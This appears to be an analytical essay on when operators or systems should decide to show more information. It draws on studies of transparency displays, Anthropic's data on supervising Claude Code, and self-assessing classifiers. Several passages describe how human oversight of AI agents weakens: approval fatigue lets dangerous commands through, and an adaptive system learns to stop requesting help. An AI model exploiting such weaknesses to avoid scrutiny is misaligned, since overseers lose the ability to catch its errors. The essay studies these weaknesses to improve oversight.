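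*How fast it is likely to improve.* The designers worry that users who don't expect slow or uneven progress will give up on the system too soon. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research in which people got frustrated when they couldn't see what their feedback had changed, partly because they expected large changes sooner than was feasible. A notice that the aid needs about 500 corrections before it improves noticeably could help the radiologist be patient.

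Such a forecast could also encourage the optimism that Solomon and colleagues observed. If the display shows that the aid is expected to improve this month, the operator may assume that it has. The forecast should therefore appear beside the measured results, so that she can see when the aid falls short of the forecast.

The designers think users should know if a system is unlikely ever to exceed 80% accuracy, because otherwise they may wait for an improvement that never comes. Operators can also use this limit to judge when further teaching has little value. If the scan aid has levelled off at 98% and its developer expects no further improvement, the radiologist could stop making corrections that only serve to train it, though she would still have to correct the diagnosis itself.

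An estimate of the ceiling depends on the conditions in which the developer made it. The 98% figure came from the old scanner's images, so the hospital should remove it from the display when the new scanner arrives. Until the hospital has checked enough new scans, the message "accuracy on this scanner not yet known" would be more useful to the radiologist than last year's figure.

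## Whether operators or systems judge better when more information is needed

While the scan aid's accuracy on the new scanner is unknown, either the radiologist or the aid has to judge which answers need a fuller explanation. She can open the explanation when she doubts an answer, or the aid can show it when some measurement crosses a threshold.

Suppose the aid is 98% reliable and the full explanation appears for 400 of every 1,000 scans. If those scans were picked at random, they would include about 8 of the aid's 20 errors. An operator or a rule that judges well would pick scans that included more of the errors. Experimenters have mostly measured the accuracy of final decisions instead, which also depends on how people use the explanations.

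### What operators choose to see

Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared people who could request information with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, the first group requested it on 68% of trials, decided faster, trusted the system more and were about as accurate. They skipped the information on about a third of trials with little or no loss of accuracy, perhaps because they knew when they could do without it or because it made little difference on those trials.

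The two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues used fixed displays for comparison. In the first, 73 students had six seconds to look over each mission before the aid's advice appeared. They rated the mission's difficulty out of 10 and then chose the low or the high display. Some missions carried a red "high risk" label, and a wrong decision on those lost them more of a cash bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. In the second experiment, 88 other students saw the advice immediately on the low display and could press a button for the high one at any time.

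| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which people chose the high display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| People who chose it every time | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

One person in five never asked for more information, although the high display appeared at once and did not clutter the screen. The researchers had avoided a delay because people in a pilot study were reluctant to ask.

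Students asked for more information when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions for which they chose the high display and 3.9 to the others. They chose the high display about as often on high-risk missions (40%) as on low-risk ones (37%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

This weakens one argument for operator control. In the formula for a display's value, *L* is the loss from a missed error, and an operator is usually the best judge of it. These students knew which missions had a higher *L* but hardly acted on it. The bonus may have been too small to matter, though Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this, because people in an earlier study with the same payment scheme checked the advice more when the risk was high. A radiologist whose patient has surgery tomorrow has a much stronger reason to look.

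How hard a mission looks is also an uncertain guide to whether the aid is wrong, because an aid can overlook a thunderstorm on a mission that looks easy. In the first experiment, students chose their display before they saw the advice, so they could not react to anything odd about it. In the second experiment, they could, but they were still no better at telling right advice from wrong than with either fixed display.

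Letting operators choose brought some of the benefits of the high display. In the first experiment, students accepted 91% of the aid's right advice when they could choose, compared with 92% on the fixed high display and 88% on the fixed low one. But they also became more inclined to agree with the aid overall, and they did not reject more of its wrong advice. They reported a higher workload when they had to choose, but there was no such difference in the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission.

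Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that people opened the high display too rarely. Comparing the missions on which people opened it with the rest would be misleading, because people opened it on harder missions, where they were more likely to make mistakes anyway. Averaged over a whole session, the high display did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, so choosing well when to open it could have helped only a little. The students were also novices who were still improving, and experts might choose differently. People would probably open the high display more often with an aid less reliable than this one, which was right 80% of the time.

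The researchers suggest giving people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, based on their own past results without the aid. In the hospital, the radiologist might see a note that her unaided readings of scans like this one had been wrong 12% of the time. She would then have a better reason to open the explanation than a feeling that the scan looks hard.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

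Programmers who use coding agents make similar judgements all day, outside a laboratory. Most of the data concern which actions programmers approve or interrupt, not how much information they display, but the data still show whether people look closely at the right moments.

Claude Code originally asked the user's permission for each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

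Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A newcomer who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). This is consistent with users paying attention, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

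For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. The students, by contrast, asked for more information when a mission looked hard. Operators may want to look more closely at difficult work but have too much of it to check.

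Claude Code can also stop and ask its user a question. Anthropic found that it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (about 3%). Users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. The two datasets cover different people, and developers who publish their sessions may be unusual, but an agent's questions look like a less dependable warning in *SWE-chat* than in Anthropic's data.

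People can object often and still miss what matters most. In *SWE-chat*, users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when the writing was shared. The two kinds of project may differ in other ways, but many security weaknesses don't affect how a program appears to work, so a user who judges by results has no reason to object to them.

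#### Fifty requests later

Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. Users had been approving 97% of the requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the actions were safe. To test whether people would reject a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and changed the text of one request in each session to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

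These figures come from a company and support its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the fall from 17% to 5% occurred among the human testers, and it is hard to explain without some loss of attention. It fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

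The contrast between plans and permissions suggests that people judge better when software asks them rarely and about larger decisions. Part of the difference must have another cause, since users can reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

Many developers say they want fewer and better-timed questions. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The users' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Check-ins triggered by unexpected events would not help much with those bugs, because nobody has noticed them yet.

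*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a tool that displays a coding agent's steps. People mostly used it to answer particular questions, such as what happened at one step, rather than to follow the whole run. Some cared mainly about the outcome. Showing details on request suits people who work this way, as long as they know what to ask.

### Whether a system can tell when it is wrong

A system that could detect its own likely errors would be better than the operator at choosing when to show more information. An image classifier usually gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the label with the highest score. Designers often use that score as a measure of the system's confidence, but a classifier can give a high score to a wrong label.

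In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network on the classifier's right and wrong answers to predict whether a given label was correct. They then compared two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used the ordinary score as its confidence, and the other used the second network's prediction.

Sixteen engineers and scientists took part, in two rounds of eight. Each worked through 50 photographs with each classifier. The screen showed the photograph and a message about whether the machine needed help. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over. If they did, they typed a label. Otherwise, the machine's answer stood.

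| First round, per 50 photographs | Ordinary score | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Takeovers when the machine was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy of person and machine together | 90% | 95% |

There were ten errors in every 50 photographs. People let through nearly half of these errors when the machine used the ordinary score, and about a quarter when it used trained self-assessment. With trained self-assessment, they also took over needlessly less than half as often. The second round had similar results. Better self-assessment therefore directed people to more of the cases where they were needed, which few of the displays in other experiments did.

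The conditions were favourable. The photographs showed single, clear objects such as ships and dogs, so anyone who took over could almost always supply the right label. A radiologist who receives the same kind of warning may examine a scan carefully and still not find the tumour. The study also had only 16 participants, all of whom had experience with AI.

Warmsley and colleagues also point out that no known method guarantees that a system will assess itself accurately, especially when it processes something new. The hospital's new scanner creates this difficulty, because a second network trained on the old scanner's images may be as inaccurate on the new ones as the aid it is supposed to assess.

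#### A system that learns not to ask

In the first round, the classifier requested help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which began at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when the participant ignored a request and rose by five when the participant took over without one. The classifier thus adjusted to how much each person wanted to be involved.

Lowering the threshold when an operator dismisses requests could go badly if the operator is complacent. If a radiologist dismissed three requests in a row, the threshold would fall from 50% to 35%. The aid would then make no request about an answer it rated only 40% likely to be right. In the second round, the researchers replaced this rule with a model that predicted whether the person would help. The same danger arises if a system holds back requests from people who seem unlikely to respond.

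Okamura and Yamada (2020) designed a system that acts in the opposite direction. According to Warmsley and colleagues, it shows a cue only when it detects overtrust or distrust. The cues improved both trust and team performance. In the hospital, a cue might tell the radiologist that she had accepted the last 40 answers about a type of scan on which the aid often errs. A later method by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) needed fewer cues and still avoided both overtrust and distrust. However, a system can detect overtrust only if it has a fair estimate of its own reliability, so a misleading estimate on the new scanner would also stop the cues from appearing.

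#### Learning from the operator's reactions

A system could instead learn its limits from the people who supervise it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of independence. At the lowest, a person does the task. At the second, the robot asks for approval before it acts, at the third it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest it acts alone. The robot records each approval, disapproval and override, and uses these records to estimate how people will respond in similar situations. It then picks the level with the lowest expected total cost, which includes the person's time.

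In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and get through doors on a campus. On the first run, it asked for approval before 46% of its actions. By the 150th, it asked for none, did 87.5% of the actions alone and left the rest to a person. It learned this from only about 275 responses. A rule called *gated exploration* required it to get permission before trying a new level of autonomy.

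Basich and colleagues prove that such a system will settle on the best level for each situation, but the proof assumes that the person responds consistently and that the system's abilities stay the same. It therefore doesn't cover a scan aid that keeps learning. The "best" level also depends on the person's responses, so the system's competence is defined by what its supervisor believes it can do. A radiologist who trusted the aid too much would teach it to work with very little checking.

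At the highest level, the robot no longer gets feedback. If the university changed the doors, nobody would be there to override the robot, so it couldn't learn from a human response that it should start asking again. A display that shows less could also reduce feedback, but it wouldn't cut it off as completely if the operator still checks every answer.

### When a low level hides its own failures

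Consider a rule that restores the full display if the radiologist corrects at least four of the aid's answers in a day of 50 scans. It reacts much sooner than a rule that waits for biopsies. If errors occur independently, the chance that it fires on a given day is

P = 1 − Σ C(50, k) qᵏ(1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* scans out of 50, and *q* is the share of answers that she corrects. This share is the aid's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that she notices.

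| Errors she notices | Fires wrongly at 98% reliability | Fires at 90% reliability | Average wait at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% of days | 75% of days | 1.3 working days |
| Half | 0.2% | 24% | 4 working days |
| A quarter | Under 0.1% | 4% | 28 working days |

The rule works well if she notices every error. If she notices only a quarter of them, the aid will give her about 140 wrong answers before the full display returns, and she will let about 100 of them through. If she notices one in five, she will make an average of one correction a day at 90% reliability. That is the same number she made at 98% when she noticed every error, so her corrections would not show that reliability had fallen.

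Lowering the threshold helps a little. If the operator notices half the errors, a rule that fires after two corrections would restore the display on 72% of days when the system is 90% reliable, but it would also raise a false alarm on 9% of days when the system is 98% reliable. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know what share of errors the operator notices, and that share may fall as she gets used to a good system.

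A low transparency level could cause this problem if the missing reasons would have helped the radiologist notice errors. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the pooled vehicle experiments found that a fuller display did not make people reject more wrong advice. Inattention may do more harm than the missing information, in which case restoring the display would come late and might not help much. Either way, the rule measures the aid and the radiologist together, so it cannot distinguish an improving aid from a radiologist who has stopped checking.

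#### Checks that do not rely on the operator

The hospital could audit the aid by having a second radiologist read some scans without seeing the aid's answer or the first radiologist's verdict. Auditing ten scans a day would add a fifth to the reading work and give the hospital 50 checked scans in the first week. If the audit found every error, the four-error rule would have a 75% chance of detecting the drop that week. At two or three scans a day, collecting the same evidence would take a month.

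The hospital has to pick the scans at random. If colleagues review only the doubtful ones, they will mostly find errors somebody already suspected.

Auditors make mistakes too, which matters more when the aid is accurate. If the second radiologist is wrong on 3% of scans, independently of the aid, she would disagree with a 98% reliable aid on nearly 5% of them, and most of those disagreements would come from her errors. The rule would then raise a false alarm in about 23% of weeks instead of 2%. A third reader should therefore settle each disagreement before it counts as an error by the aid.

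Results from biopsies and follow-up examinations come too late to protect the first patients, but they can show how well the faster checks work. If results over several months confirm 20 errors, and the radiologist corrected 8 of them at the time, she was noticing about 40%. The hospital could then adjust the threshold. It would need to follow up a sample of the cases the system cleared as well as those it flagged.

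Test cases with known answers measure the operator's attention more quickly. Anthropic's dangerous command was one such case. The hospital could use its old scans both to check for steering and to see whether the radiologist still questions the aid's answers, but they would not show how reliable the aid is on the new scanner's images.

When mistakes are reversible, a system can also make it less important to catch them in time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions, so they need not spot every problem before approving an action. The museum could likewise undo a batch of wrong tags. A hospital can correct a report that missed a tumour, but it cannot undo the delay in finding it.

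Claude Code already uses a similar trigger. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The count includes only actions that the check recognised as dangerous, so dangerous actions that it missed don't trigger a return to the user. The program also then relies on the sort of human review that did badly in Anthropic's experiment. A user who has just seen three blocks may review actions more carefully than one answering a fiftieth routine request, but the experiment did not test this.

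### Indirect evidence from other automation

Research on who should switch automation on and off is indirect evidence about who should decide when more information is needed, because taking over a task is different from explaining advice about it.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an experiment in which people supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes to its icons. In some sessions, they had no help identifying targets from the aircraft. In others, the system turned on automatic target recognition at a set point, regardless of their performance. In the rest, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

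After the automation started, people noticed more changes with either kind than without it, and they noticed the most with the kind that responded to their performance. They also answered questions about the wider situation better. Their workload was lower with both kinds than with none.

The same paper reports a similar result from Hilburn and colleagues (1997), who gave military air traffic controllers an aid for planning aircraft descents. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

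Both experiments favour automatic control over a fixed setting, but neither let operators decide for themselves. The Purdue tests also compared automatic transparency only with fixed displays. The US Army experiment with aviators comes closer to a direct comparison. Aviators who could decline a change understood the wider situation better than those on whom the system forced it. But the system chose the timing in both conditions, so the experiment did not test whether the aviators would have timed the changes better.

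The system in the map experiment also had an advantage that few real systems share. The simulator had changed the icons itself, so it could immediately identify which changes the person had missed. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that measures of performance may be impractical on real missions because they take tens of seconds to many minutes to respond. In the hospital, the comparable measurement would come far too late unless the radiologist's work included cases with known answers.
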